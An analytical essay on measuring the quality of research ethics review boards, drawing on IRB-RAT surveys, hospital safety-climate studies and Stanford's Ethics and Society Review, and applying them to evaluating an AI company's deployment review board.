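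They also let respondents answer "I don't know/ I have no experience" when rating the actual board. Of 71 people, 41 could not say whether members came to meetings well prepared, and 37 of 73 could not say whether members with a conflict of interest abstained. Earlier published studies had not offered this option, so some of their respondents were probably guessing. These answers also affect how an evaluator should calculate the gap between ideal and actual ratings. On whether members were well prepared, 71 people rated the ideal board, but only 30 felt able to rate the actual one. Subtracting one average from the other would compare different groups, so the researchers calculated each person's gap first.

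Average ideal ratings were higher than actual ratings for every statement except the one about lay members. The largest gap was for timeliness, which averaged 6.63 for the ideal board and 3.80 for the actual one. Respondents also wanted boards to behave more like allies, have more resources, take responsibility for errors and delays, and be more flexible about consent. Labude and colleagues sorted the statements into a grid by importance and size of gap, and 16 were above average on both. Such a grid helps in choosing what to fix first, but because it uses averages, it will show relative strengths and weaknesses however good or bad the board is.

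Answers to the general questions were more favourable. Of the 98 people who answered them, 86% thought IRB review helped protect participants, but only 50% thought it improved scientific validity, and 45% thought it had no effect on validity. Some respondents evidently found review useful for one purpose but not the other, which a single overall rating would have hidden. They were better placed to judge scientific validity than safety, because researchers can see whether the board's comments improved their studies.

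Two of the 45 statements add detail to that 86%. Respondents gave their boards 5.79 for treating the protection of participants as their primary function, close to the ideal of 6.39. They gave only 4.60 for conscientious and informed analysis of benefits and risks, against an ideal of 6.37. They seem to have trusted the boards' intentions more than their analysis. An AI company would want to know if its engineers felt the same way about its deployment review board, because the remedy would be more expertise or better evidence, not further statements of commitment to safety.

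Opinions also varied with the kind of research. People with experience of data-only studies rated their actual boards lower on 12 statements, including members' knowledge of procedures and law. Labude and colleagues suggest that these researchers may see less need for review because they never meet the participants, or that boards may struggle with the technical side of data-only research. An AI board could face either problem and could not tell from a low rating alone which one it had.

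The order of the ideal ratings was similar to that in the first American sample, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation with an Indian study was only 0.48. Researchers in different places agree on some things, such as the value of a quick answer, but it isn't safe to assume that one country's priorities apply in another.

### Testing the Chinese version

Liu and colleagues tested the tool more thoroughly in Hunan Province. Two translators put it into Chinese, two others translated it back into English, and Koocher commented on the result. Eight people with different roles in ethics review checked whether the content suited China. The team then sent the questionnaire to a chat group of IRB members, staff and researchers and asked them to pass it on. Of the 587 completed questionnaires, the team discarded 117 from people who neither worked in the relevant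 IRBs nor submitted research to them, leaving 470.

The main measure of reliability was Cronbach's alpha, which shows how strongly the answers to different statements go together. Its maximum is normally 1, and researchers often accept anything above 0.7. Liu and colleagues found 0.989 for the ideal ratings and 0.992 for the actual ones. These values look superb, but alpha also rises with the number of statements. If all statements vary equally, then

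$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

where $k$ is the number of statements and $\bar r$ is the average correlation between them. With 45 statements, a modest average correlation of 0.3 already produces an alpha of 0.95. To reach 0.992, the average correlation has to be about 0.73.

Respondents who thought their board kept good records also tended to think it was unbiased, competent and polite. Good boards may be good at everything, or many respondents may have had one general impression of their board and expressed it 45 times. In the second case, we would learn little more from a long questionnaire than from a satisfaction score. With the same average correlation, 12 statements would still give an alpha of 0.97, so a company has no strong statistical reason to make its employees rate 45.

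The team also used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests whether the answers group into the eight themes. The fit was acceptable after two adjustments for pairs of overlapping statements. Agreement among the eight experts was weaker, at 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers in Peru had earlier cut their Spanish version to 29 statements to improve its statistical properties, so the full set may not suit every setting. These results mostly concern whether the answers are consistent with one another, and neither the Singaporean nor the Chinese team checked whether boards with higher ratings made better decisions.

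In a later national survey of 757 people, the Chinese researchers gave the ideal board an average of 6.21 and the actual one 5.80. Their ratings of the actual board were higher than Singapore's on all 45 statements. Liu and colleagues recruited respondents through chat groups that had grown out of training events for IRBs and researchers, and 84% had received ethics training in the previous three years, which may have raised the ratings. People in different countries may also use a seven-point scale differently, so the higher ratings are weak evidence that Chinese boards are better. A company that wants to know whether its board is improving would learn more by repeatedly asking comparable groups of its own staff the same questions.

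### Many questionnaires, little testing

Despite these doubts, the IRB-RAT has been tested more than most of its competitors. Nicholls and colleagues searched for empirical research on the quality of research ethics review and found 198 studies, published between 1979 and 2014. Ninety-two of them used surveys. Of those, 63 surveyed committee members and 28 surveyed researchers, but only four surveyed the research participants whom the committees are meant to protect. None of the 198 studies based its design on a theory of what makes review good or effective, and none was a controlled trial.

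Many researchers had made their own questionnaires, understandably, because boards face different local problems. But this makes the results difficult to compare and gives researchers little reason to test each other's questions. Nicholls and colleagues identified several tools that others might reuse and found "little–if any–validation" of them. The IRB-RAT was the only one that had been used in a replication study.

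Later researchers have done somewhat better. Besides the Singaporean and Chinese work, Sattah, D'Anniballe and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating research ethics committees in Vietnam and Laos*, translated an already validated self-assessment tool. *Institutional review boards in Saudi Arabia* also reports a survey that used an existing self-assessment tool, covering topics including membership, minutes and resources. Reusing questions lets results accumulate. But self-assessment relies on a committee's account of itself, and these tools mainly cover structure and process.

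*A World Health Organization tool for assessing research ethics oversight systems* takes a more sceptical approach, directing assessors to check a committee's practice as well as its policies. For example, they find out whether the committee has a policy of inviting outside experts when its members lack the expertise, and how often it invites them. The same two questions would suit an AI board that claims to have access to independent testers. Measurement is no more settled in hospitals' clinical ethics services, which advise on patient care. *Evaluating assessment tools of the quality of clinical ethics consultations*, a review of 104 articles, found existing assessments piecemeal. An AI company that copies a questionnaire from medicine should therefore not assume that anyone has shown what a high score means.

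### Whose ideal should the board meet?

The biggest problem with the IRB-RAT is that, under its instructions, scientists rate what would help them do their best work. A scientist might reasonably choose a quick, courteous board that is flexible about consent forms. But the board is there to protect the people she studies, who may have other priorities. A board could close every gap between its actual and ideal ratings by serving scientists well and still fail to protect the people they study.

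The scoring makes this worse because a high total can hide low ratings on participants' rights. Liu and colleagues describe adding the ratings together and treating a higher total for the actual board as better performance. Only four of the 45 statements are in the participants' rights theme. A board that received 1 on all four and 7 on everything else would score 291 points out of 315, an average of almost 6.5. This is an extreme case, and some statements in other themes also concern protection, such as the one on weighing benefits against risks. On the other hand, a board gets a higher rating on one of the four for having flexible standards for informed consent. IRB employees in the Chinese national survey considered that statement the least important of all 45.

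The ratings for lay members show how the problem might arise. Researchers in the United States and Singapore gave them the lowest ideal rating. Labude and colleagues point out that IRBs include lay members partly to voice the concerns of potential participants and to check that ordinary people can understand the information they receive. A board that used the gaps between actual and ideal ratings to plan reforms might remove the members most useful to participants.

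There is a reasonable case for asking submitters what they want. In *Fairness and common sense can ease tensions* (2006), Koocher describes a good IRB as one that helps researchers do what they want in a way that protects participants. He and Keith-Spiegel had also collected anonymous accounts from researchers who felt mistreated by their boards. Some researchers hid controversial parts of a study among boring details or left them out, and one routinely began collecting data before approval. If unfair treatment encourages people to hide things, a board that treats submitters better may also protect participants better. We can't tell from these anecdotes how often this happens, or whether a friendlier board would have prevented it. But an AI board depends on product teams for much of its evidence, so it has good reason to care whether they think it is fair.

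An evaluator can therefore keep asking submitters, but should define the ideal separately for each stakeholder group. Submitters could keep the original instruction. Review board members could rate what they need to reach a decision they can defend, and safety researchers what they need for a warning to get a serious hearing. Executives could rate what would let them rely on the board's advice, and directors what would let them oversee the board. Customers could rate what they would need before trusting a coding agent with their files. All groups would rate the same statements, so the evaluator could see where they want different things.

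Sending the same form to more groups is not enough. In *Prioritizing initiatives for institutional review board (IRB) quality improvement*, Hall, Feske and colleagues surveyed both members and investigators at ten Veterans Affairs IRBs, and the Chinese surveys included IRB staff as well as researchers. But the instruction that Liu and colleagues quote begins "As an investigator", which doesn't fit an IRB secretary. We can't tell whether she would rate what helps her own work, what she thinks investigators need, or what she believes a good board should do.

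The analysis should also keep each group's ideal separate. Suppose that submitters give a board's power to postpone a launch an ideal rating of 3, while safety staff give it 7, and both groups rate the actual board at 3. The submitters have no gap and the safety staff have a gap of 4, so an average gap of 2 describes neither group. The company still has to decide whose ideal should carry more weight, which depends on the board's purpose. If the board was chartered to prevent harm to customers, the submitters' satisfaction with its limited power is a poor reason not to strengthen it.

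### Twelve statements for a deployment review board

The statements below are untested examples of what a similar questionnaire for an AI deployment review board could include. Each respondent would rate every statement from 1 to 7 for the ideal board, using the instruction for their position, and then for the actual board. When rating the actual board, they could also answer "I don't know".

Each statement is meant to make only one claim. The IRB-RAT follows this rule less strictly. One of its most highly rated statements describes a board that both upholds participants' rights and facilitates research, so a respondent who thinks her board does only one of these has no clear way to answer. The list also omits speed, because the dates in the case files are a better measure of it.

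In the table, "yes" means that people in that position can usually rate the actual board from experience. "Some" means that only those who have been involved in such a case can do so.

| A board… | Members | Submitters | Safety staff | Executives | Directors | Affected outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Independence** | | | | | | |
| 1. whose members' pay does not depend on the launch | yes | no | no | yes | some | no |
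| 2. whose members keep their seats after opposing a launch | yes | no | some | yes | some | no |
| **Access to evidence** | | | | | | |
| 3. that receives the full test results before it decides | yes | some | yes | no | no | no |
| 4. that can obtain another test when it has doubts | yes | yes | yes | some | no | no |
| 5. that sees every release its rules cover | no | some | some | some | no | no |
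| **Reasons given** | | | | | | |
| 6. that explains its conditions clearly enough for a team to carry them out | no | yes | some | no | no | no |
| **Power to delay** | | | | | | |
| 7. that can postpone a launch until a serious question has an answer | yes | yes | some | yes | some | no |
| 8. that gets written reasons when an executive overrides it | yes | no | no | yes | some | no |
| **Follow-up** | | | | | | |
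| 9. that checks after launch whether the team has kept to its conditions | yes | yes | some | no | no | no |
| 10. that responds to reports of harm from a released product | yes | some | some | some | no | some |
| **Response to dissent** | | | | | | |
| 11. that lets safety staff raise objections without going through their managers | yes | no | yes | no | no | no |
| 12. that passes on its members' dissenting views to whoever makes the final decision | yes | no | no | yes | some | no |

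The marks would vary between companies. In a small company, safety staff may attend every meeting and know almost as much as the members. But nobody can answer all twelve statements. Even members, who can answer the most, can't know about releases that nobody submitted, and they may think a condition is clear when the product team doesn't know how to meet it.

The column for outsiders is nearly empty. They can rate how important each statement is to them, but they might rate only the tenth from experience, and only if they reported harm and waited for a reply. The company could still use their ideal ratings and check the board's actual performance in its records. Leaving outsiders out of the survey would bring back the problem with the original tool, because the people with the most contact with the board would define what it should be.

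"I don't know" answers can also be informative. If most submitters don't know whether the board checks compliance with its conditions after launch, perhaps nobody has checked theirs, or someone checks without telling them. The evaluator should report how many people in each position answered this way, because an average rating of 6 from three people means little if forty others didn't know.

Before sending out the questionnaire, the evaluator should ask a few people from each position what they take each statement to mean. A director might read "postpone a launch" as a formal veto, while an engineer might read it as an informal request by email. Statistical validation will be harder. Liu and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of five to ten respondents per statement, which would mean 60 to 120 people for these twelve. A large AI developer may have that many submitters but perhaps only eight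 board members, so it would make more sense to read the members' answers individually and ask them about anything surprising.

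## Why people in different positions rate the same board differently

The clearest comparison of how people who work on IRBs and people who submit research to them rate the same boards comes from American veterans' hospitals. Hall and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to 680 people connected with ten IRBs, nine at Veterans Affairs medical centres and the department's central IRB. The 390 respondents were 165 IRB members and staff (65.5% of those asked) and 225 investigators and project coordinators (52.6%). They rated their ideal and actual boards on 27 statements adapted from the IRB-RAT.

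Overall, respondents rated their boards closest to the ideal on protecting human subjects, treating investigators with respect and acting properly on alleged scientific misconduct. The boards fell furthest short on duplicate forms, slow reviews and incomplete reasons for decisions. The high rating for protection calls for some caution because the survey did not include research subjects. The complaint about duplicate forms is easier to trust because investigators fill in the forms and IRB staff process them.

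### Two disagreements in opposite directions

Members thought their boards were nearly ideal in their willingness to reverse earlier decisions, while investigators thought the boards were far from ideal in this respect. Investigators thought members' knowledge of procedures and policy was nearly ideal, but the members themselves thought it was far from ideal.

If insiders always rated themselves higher, members would have given the more favourable answer on both statements. An evaluator therefore can't correct for insiders' bias by subtracting a point from every member's rating. Members may still be generous about most things, since two statements out of 27 don't show how often members give the more favourable answer. They may also flatter themselves selectively. They have nothing to lose by believing they are open-minded, but admitting that they don't know the regulations might get them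 a training budget. Anyone who holds this view should predict in advance which statements will show the bias, because otherwise it could explain any result.

There are also innocent explanations. A member knows how she would respond to a good appeal, while an investigator knows only what happened to his own appeal, or that he decided appealing wasn't worth the trouble. The member has also watched her colleagues argue about what a rule means, but the investigator receives only a confidently worded letter citing it.

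Because Hall and colleagues compared the actual board with an ideal, the disagreement about knowledge could have two sources. Members may have thought they knew less than investigators supposed, or they may have wanted a higher level of knowledge. With separate ratings, an evaluator can tell these apart:

$$G_m - G_s = (I_m - I_s) - (A_m - A_s)$$

Here $G$ is a group's ideal–actual gap, $I$ its ideal rating and $A$ its actual rating, with $m$ for members and $s$ for submitters.

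In the national survey in China by Liu and colleagues, IRB employees rated the ideal board 6.25 on the competence theme and the actual one 5.62, a gap of 0.63. Researchers gave 6.22 and 5.79, a gap of 0.43. Of the 0.20 difference between the gaps, 0.17 comes from the actual ratings, so the employees wanted about the same competence as the researchers but thought their boards had less of it.

That difference is small on a seven-point scale, and the two Chinese groups may not have rated the same boards. Their overall ratings of actual boards were almost equal, at 5.75 for employees and 5.80 for researchers. Still, the difference is another case of insiders judging more harshly.

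A direct test of knowledge could show who is right at the veterans' hospitals. Mhaskar, Pathak and colleagues (2015), in *Those Responsible for Approving Research Studies Have Poor Knowledge*, tested IRB members at major American research universities on the design of clinical studies and found that their knowledge was poor. The questionnaire didn't cover IRB procedure, which is what the disagreement is about, but a similar one could.

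### What each position can see, gain and lose

The table below lists six stakeholder positions around an AI review body. Its entries are inferred from the review steps described earlier, not taken from surveys, and some entries will be wrong for any particular company.

| Position | Usually sees | Usually does not see | Could gain | Could lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | The papers, the discussion and the whole run of cases that reach the body | Projects that nobody submitted, and how teams carry out conditions | Influence over launches, staff and budget | Colleagues' goodwill, their seats, and their reputations after a bad approval |
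| Submitters | The form, the questions, the delay and the decision in their own cases | The discussion, and other teams' cases | A safer product, and someone to share the blame if it fails | Their launch date, and perhaps a bonus |
| Safety staff | Test results, including those left out of the summary | Commercial arguments and private talks among executives | A serious hearing for their warnings | Influence, and their managers' goodwill |
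| Executives | The body's advice, the cost of delay and their own overrides | Results that staff left out, and teams' ways around the review | A defence if regulators or journalists ask questions | Revenue, and freedom to decide |
| Directors | Management's reports and major incidents | Routine cases and informal pressure on members | Assurance that they are doing their duty | Their reputations, and possibly money in a lawsuit |
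| Affected outsiders | The product, and any harm it does to them | Nearly everything about the review, often including its existence | Protection from harm | Files, money or health if review fails, and a useful product if it is too strict |

Submitters feel the full burden of a review but only part of its benefit. The engineers who had to build the sandbox resented the work, while the customers whose files it protected hardly noticed the delay. Submitters and customers could therefore rate the same board differently even if everyone answered honestly and with some care.

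People can also describe the same behaviour differently. Labude and colleagues summarise earlier research in which researchers saw IRBs' interventions as attempts to control them, while the IRBs thought they were helping. Researchers felt that IRBs had considerable power, but the boards thought they were simply applying regulations. Some researchers gave up certain studies because they feared rejection, which the boards seem to have regarded as an unfortunate but inevitable side effect. The same disagreement could easily arise at an AI company. If a team abandons a risky feature before submitting it for review, its engineers may see that as a drawback of the process, while the board members never hear about the feature.

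One person can also hold more than one position. An engineer may sit on the review body and submit her own projects to it, and a safety researcher may prepare the body's papers. The Chinese survey included 37 people who were both IRB employees and researchers. They gave the actual board an average rating of 5.67, slightly lower than either of the larger groups did. The differences weren't statistically significant, so they don't show that people with both roles are more critical. But an evaluator should still record such overlaps, because people who know both sides can help explain why the others disagree.

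Two groups might rate the same board differently for at least four reasons. They may have seen different cases, know different things about the same case, apply different standards, or have different interests. Each of these would produce a somewhat different pattern of answers.

### Different cases

Suppose our invented software company's board reviewed 40 projects last year. It approved 36 small projects, each with a team of two engineers, within three days. The other four were big launches with twenty engineers each, and each of those reviews took eight weeks. A survey of all 152 engineers would find that 80 of them, or 53%, had been through a slow review. The board's members would remember its reviews as mostly quick, and they would also be right, because only 10% of the reviews were slow.

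If board members and submitters disagree because they have seen different cases, they should agree when they rate the same case, and submitters who worked on different projects should rate the board differently. An evaluator can test this by asking people from both groups, soon after a decision, to rate only how the board handled that case. If those ratings match while the general ones differ, the evaluator should count each case equally, so that a team of twenty doesn't have ten times the weight of a team of two.

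The same problem can affect opinions about appeals. A board might grant most of the few appeals it receives, while most teams never appeal because they expect to lose. Board members remember the successful appeals and may reasonably think the board is flexible, but the teams that never appealed have only seen its decisions go unchanged. This might be part of what happened at the veterans' hospitals, though the survey results can't show whether it was.

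### Different information

People may rate a board differently because they know different things about the same case. Board members reviewing our coding agent may know that they asked for another test and an executive refused to pay for it, while the product team knows only that the board took a long time and then imposed a vague condition.

If two groups rate a board differently because one has more access to it, they should disagree more about things only that group can see, such as how members prepare, than about things both can see, such as the length of the form. The group with less access should also give more "I don't know" answers, if the questionnaire allows them.

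To test this, an evaluator could write a neutral account of the case, with its dates, test results, reasons and any appeal. A random half of the members and submitters would read it before rating how the board handled the case, and the other half would not. If missing information caused the disagreement, members' and submitters' ratings should be closer together among those who read the account than among those who didn't. Reading it should hardly change their ideal ratings, because learning what the board did shouldn't change what they want from it. Someone outside the board should write the account, or submitters may treat it as publicity.

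Letting people watch the work themselves is more ambitious, but it has risks. Tucker and Singer (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Management-By-Walking-Around*, randomly selected 19 hospitals for an 18-month programme in which senior managers observed front-line work, asked staff for ideas and worked with them on problems. On average, the programme made performance worse. This result is compatible with the information explanation, because a programme could bring managers' opinions closer to those of staff and still harm performance. But a company that plans to send executives to watch safety reviews should check whether the visits help.

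### Different standards

A product manager and a safety researcher may both know that a review took three weeks, but he thinks it was slow and she thinks it was hasty. More facts about the case won't necessarily resolve their disagreement, because they have different views on how much checking a launch needs.

If people rate a board differently because their standards differ, they should give similar answers to factual questions and different answers to evaluative ones. They should also describe different ideal boards. IRB employees in China gave their highest ideal rating, 6.58, to the statement that a board's primary function is to protect human participants. That statement wasn't among the researchers' top five, which did include timely review. The statement about working with investigators to resolve disagreements was among the employees' five least important, but researchers in Singapore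 ranked it third. National differences may explain part of this contrast, since researchers in China also ranked the statement lower than those in Singapore did.

These differences in priorities were fairly modest. Even the employees' lower-ranked statements averaged near 6, and the two Chinese groups' overall ideal ratings did not differ significantly. The ranking shows what each group might give up first, but it doesn't show that either cares little about protection.

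A good way to test whether people hold different standards is to give them all the same short, complete account of a case from another company, unrelated to their own work, and ask what a good board should have done. Since everyone has the same information and nobody's own launch is affected, any remaining disagreement probably reflects different standards. Some cases should give caution a real drawback, because otherwise people can recommend every possible test without revealing how much delay they would accept for safety.

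### Different interests

People may also give the answer that benefits them. Submitters who want faster launches have a reason to call the board slow, but so do members who want more staff, so self-interest won't necessarily lead members to praise the board. If self-interest explains the answers, they should change when the consequences for the respondent change. Some of this bias is deliberate, as when an employee fears reprisal for an honest answer, but people probably don't notice some of it.

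An evaluator could compare people who worked on the same project and read the same papers, but had different amounts to lose from a delay. Suppose one engineer's bonus depends on the launch date and another's doesn't. If the engineer with the bonus is consistently harsher about the board's power to postpone a launch, across many such pairs, financial interest is a plausible reason. Another is that people who get such bonuses may already care more about speed.

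The company could get a cleaner answer by sending a random half of the responses to the committee that sets the board's budget and the rest only to an outside researcher, and telling respondents truthfully where theirs will go. The two groups would have similar knowledge and standards on average, so a difference between their ratings would show the effect of the audience. That effect might include embarrassment as well as self-interest.

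### Applying the tests to one disagreement

Suppose members rate the board 2.0 points higher than submitters do on how clearly it explains its conditions. When both groups rate the same recent case, the difference falls to 1.5. After both have read a full account of that case, it falls to 0.7. When they rate a similar case from another company, in which neither group has a stake, the difference is 0.5.

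In this invented example, different cases account for about 0.5 of the original difference of 2.0, information for 0.8, interests for 0.2 and standards for the remaining 0.5. The company would benefit most from showing people what happened in one another's cases. If the difference had stayed near 2.0 until the last step and then disappeared, the company would do better to examine bonuses and budgets.

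This calculation is rough because a different order of tests could divide the same disagreement differently, and people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. The case from another company may also be clearer. The results are more useful for choosing what to investigate next than for assigning exact shares of the disagreement.

### Managers and front-line staff in hospitals

Hospital researchers have studied a similar disagreement in much larger samples. They measure safety climate, meaning how employees perceive the policies, procedures and practices that show how seriously their workplace takes safety. *Patient Safety Climate in US hospitals* reports a survey by Sara Singer and three colleagues of 18,361 randomly selected staff at 92 hospitals in 2004 and 2005. The researchers calculated the percentage of answers that were "problematic", or inconsistent with a good safety climate.

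*Perception of patient safety climate in hospitals varies by management level*, a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for health care quality research, reports that 17.6% of front-line workers' answers were problematic, compared with 12.4% of senior managers'. In the researchers' statistical comparison, the rate of problematic answers was 4.8 percentage points higher among front-line workers than among senior managers, and 3.1 points higher among supervisors than among senior managers. The difference appeared on seven of the eight aspects of safety climate that the researchers measured.

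The difference was wider in veterans' hospitals, where 9.8% of senior managers' answers were problematic, compared with 18.3% of other staff's, according to AHRQ's *Veterans Administration hospitals have a generally positive safety climate*. *An Overview of Patient Safety Climate in the VA*, which reports the same survey, adds that clinicians perceived a worse climate than non-clinicians. This fits the idea that people closer to patients see more of what goes wrong, though clinicians may also have stricter standards.

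The larger survey's results for nurses and physicians help a little in choosing between explanations. Among nurses, 19.1% of front-line workers' answers were problematic, compared with 11.5% of senior managers' answers. Among physicians, the figures were 17.0% and 16.1%. The researchers suggested that most senior physician-managers still treat patients, while other managers usually stop when promoted. If so, continuing to see the work may keep managers' opinions close to those of their staff. Physicians might also keep their profession's standards after promotion, or worry less about pleasing the hospital because they could return to full-time practice.

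About 30% of all respondents reported at least one instance of unsafe care, and that percentage varied little between managers and front-line staff. This complicates the information explanation, because it suggests senior managers were not simply unaware that unsafe care occurred. The figure doesn't show how many instances each person saw, so senior managers may still have seen fewer, or they may have been quicker to treat an instance as an exception.

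Researchers have also compared these survey ratings with what happened to patients. *Relationship of safety climate and safety performance in hospitals* compares ratings from 91 hospitals with indicators of possible safety problems from Medicare records. Patients had a lower risk of these problems where front-line staff perceived a better safety climate, but senior managers' perceptions did not predict the risk.

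Hansen, Williams and Singer, in *Perceptions of Hospital Safety Climate and Incidence of Readmission*, compared staff surveys from 2006 and 2007 with 30-day readmission rates reported for 2008 in 67 hospitals, adjusting for patients' age, sex and some of their other illnesses. For each group of staff, they compared ratings of 12 aspects of safety climate with readmissions for heart attack and for heart failure, making 24 comparisons. Front-line staff's ratings had a statistically significant association with readmissions in 11 of the 24, and senior managers' ratings in 3. Staff ratings as a whole had no significant association with readmissions for pneumonia.

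The contrast between the groups is less certain than 11 against 3 suggests. For heart failure, the coefficient linking a worse overall climate to more readmissions was 0.163 for front-line staff (95% confidence interval 0.041 to 0.286) and 0.065 for senior managers (−0.013 to 0.143). The intervals overlap, so managers' ratings could be nearly as informative as front-line staff's. Some hospitals had as few as six senior managers among the respondents, and averages from so few people are noisier, which tends to hide a real association.

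As they had predicted, Hansen and colleagues also found that nurses' overall ratings tracked readmissions for heart failure, while physicians' tracked readmissions for heart attacks. After heart failure, patients depend heavily on nurses' discharge instructions and arrangements, whereas the outcome of a heart attack depends more on procedures that physicians perform. Each group's ratings seem to have been most useful for the work it knew best. For an AI board, that would mean relying on safety staff about test results and on support staff about whether a safeguard still works, rather than on one group for everything.

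Seniority alone doesn't predict who will be more positive. *Patient Safety Climate* (Nelson, Stone and colleagues, 2011) compared ratings of senior managers' engagement with safety in 149 California hospitals. Infection preventionists gave an average rating of 21.4, while quality directors, who would usually be more senior, gave 20.4. The directors may have worked closely enough with senior managers to see how engaged they really were.

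We don't know whether engineers' ratings of an AI review board would predict incidents as nurses' ratings predicted readmissions. There are far fewer AI companies than hospitals, and their launches vary more than cases of the same illness. But the hospital studies are a good reason not to rely on executives' ratings alone. If executives are pleased with the board and safety staff are not, the company shouldn't assume that the executives have a broader view.

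### When disagreement is information and when it is error

A disagreement is informative when people rate the same board over the same period, understand the statement in the same way and know something about the matter. Suppose members rate the clarity of the board's conditions at 6 and submitters rate it at 3. The submitters have to carry out the conditions, so if they can't understand them, the conditions are unclear, even if they seemed obvious to the members in the meeting.

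Both groups can also be right, because the organisation treats them differently. In the survey of 92 hospitals, 33.8% of front-line workers mentioned fear of blame or punishment for a mistake, compared with 18.8% of senior managers, and each group may have accurately described what it would face. A review board could similarly be patient with a vice president and curt with a junior engineer, in which case their different ratings of its courtesy would reflect how it treats each of them.

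When people rate a board differently because their standards differ, better measurement won't settle whose standards the board should meet. But it can keep executives from presenting a dispute about acceptable risk as a misunderstanding that training could fix.

Other disagreements come from how the evaluator collected or combined the answers. Suppose everyone who deals with one board rates it 6, and everyone who deals with another rates it 4. If 80% of the members who reply belong to the higher-rated board, the members' average will be 5.6. If 80% of the submitters who reply deal with the lower-rated board, the submitters' average will be 4.4. The groups appear to differ by 1.2 points even though they agree about each board. Hall and colleagues found noteworthy differences between sites, so this is a practical concern, and an evaluator should compare groups within each board before combining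 the results.

Guesses, ambiguous wording and small groups also cause errors. On a board of eight, one member who changes a rating from 6 to 2 after a bad meeting lowers the members' average by half a point. If a difference between groups disappears when the evaluator repeats the question a month later, and the board hasn't changed, the difference was probably noise.

The easiest way to check a rating is to ask the person what happened that led them to give it. A submitter may describe a specific event, such as the board rejecting his appeal in March without opening the new test results. If he says only that everyone knows the board never changes its mind, he is reporting its reputation, which shouldn't count as another observation of how the board handles appeals.

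## What people have said about AI review boards so far

Researchers have asked people about AI review bodies in only a few studies. These cover a university funding board, a police force's data ethics committee, and unnamed boards in hospitals, banks and other organisations. None covers a named frontier AI developer. The most thorough study comes from Stanford University, where researchers had to go through an ethics review before receiving a grant.

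### A review that holds back the money

Under American federal rules, an institutional review board (IRB) should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Many IRBs also decline to review AI research that involves no human subjects. A group of Stanford faculty set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to consider the risks that IRBs leave out. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the program's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals. The ESR has influence because Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) has agreed not to release a grant until the review is complete.

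Applicants attach a statement of a page or more to their proposal, describing the risks to society, to particular groups within it, and to the rest of the world. They then state principles that anyone in their field should follow to reduce those risks, and explain how their own design applies them. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

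HAI sends the ESR only the proposals it would like to fund. At least two professors read each one, usually one who knows the general field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must respond before it will recommend funding. Applicants receive the comments but not the scores. The first comments are anonymous, and the panel's chairs handle any later exchange, so that professors don't have to confront their colleagues. The panel can recommend against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision.

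One team, for example, wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work. Its statement acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse them and promised to take privacy seriously, without saying how. The panel asked for specific design features. After talking to one of the chairs, the team described how it would protect its data, but not what would happen once a company sold the technology. It eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why they matter, in every paper from the project, and the panel accepted this. Anyone can read the papers to check whether the team kept its promise, but the employers who would misuse the sensors might not read them.

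Of the 41 proposals, six were for large grants and 35 were for smaller "seed" grants. The panel required a response from all six large projects and ten of the seed projects, and it eventually supported all 41.

### What the Stanford researchers said

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the 35 seed projects and received responses from 23 projects. Interviewers who belonged to neither the ESR nor HAI's faculty then spoke to 16 grantees from 15 projects. The evaluation left out the large grants, the only group in which every team had to respond to the panel.

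In the survey, 58% said that the review had influenced the design of their project. Of the 16 grantees interviewed, four could name a concrete change. One of these teams was thinking of making privacy its main research question, with well-being in buildings as just one application. Six other grantees were at too early a stage to name a change but expected the review to shape their work. Five saw no change, and the last had already collected the data that the panel was worried about. Some of the 58% had probably thought harder about their project without yet doing anything differently, so the figure doesn't measure how many projects became safer. Thinking harder may still be worthwhile, and eight grantees said the process had raised issues that were new to them.

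Everyone who answered the survey was willing to submit to the ESR again, but 37% of those who had not had to respond to the panel would do so only if required. All of those who had responded to the panel would submit voluntarily, even though the review had been more work for them. Perhaps they also got more out of it, but too few people answered to tell. The published percentages fit a survey of about 26 people, of whom probably only six or seven had responded to the panel. One different answer among them would have changed that group's result by about 15 percentage points.

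Few interviewees found the review burdensome and none wanted a shorter statement, but nearly all said they would not have had time for a more demanding process. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses of its own technology to avoid embarrassment in front of the panel. Another, after several exchanges with the panel, felt that the last exchange was "busy work" because the questions weren't going to change the design.

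A more common complaint was that the ESR gave too little help. Some researchers said the panel raised concerns without indicating how serious they were. The panel did score seriousness from 1 to 5, but kept the scores private. That may be reasonable, since applicants might argue about the number instead of the problem, but the next evaluation could test whether sharing it helps. The panel's comments also support the complaint, since panelists raised new risks for 26 of the 35 seed projects but suggested ways to reduce a risk for only six.

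Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the review made researchers more interested in ethics, because they did not measure anyone's attitudes beforehand. They also note that a few grantees had applied partly because of the ESR, and that people who like ethics review may have been more willing to take part in the study. They describe their whole analysis as exploratory, with no hypotheses set out in advance.

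Nobody who answered the survey had lost a grant because of the ESR, since HAI wanted to fund all of their projects and the panel supported every one. People tend to think better of an authority that gives them what they want, so it is hard to know how much of their goodwill was a response to the review and how much to the grant. Eleven of the 16 interviewees thought, to varying degrees, that the ESR should be able to reject an especially problematic proposal, but none had experienced this. Five of the eleven strongly preferred that the panel first try to improve a proposal by working with the applicants. One medical researcher doubted that the panel should have the authority to reject proposals unless it would also take the blame if a project it had approved went wrong. It seems reasonable to ask the same of an AI company's board.

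In the survey, 73% of respondents also agreed that the review had made public criticism of their project less likely. Most were near the start of their research, so this was a prediction. It also concerned the project's reputation, and a harmful project can escape criticism if nobody notices the harm.

The people who designed the ESR also evaluated it. They used outside interviewers and kept one co-author, a dean who supervised some of the participants, away from the data. But they did not survey the panelists about the process. They mention that at least one panelist wanted to veto several projects, and that panelists tended to act as reviewers when the organisers wanted coaches. A survey might have shown how many panelists thought the process was too lenient.

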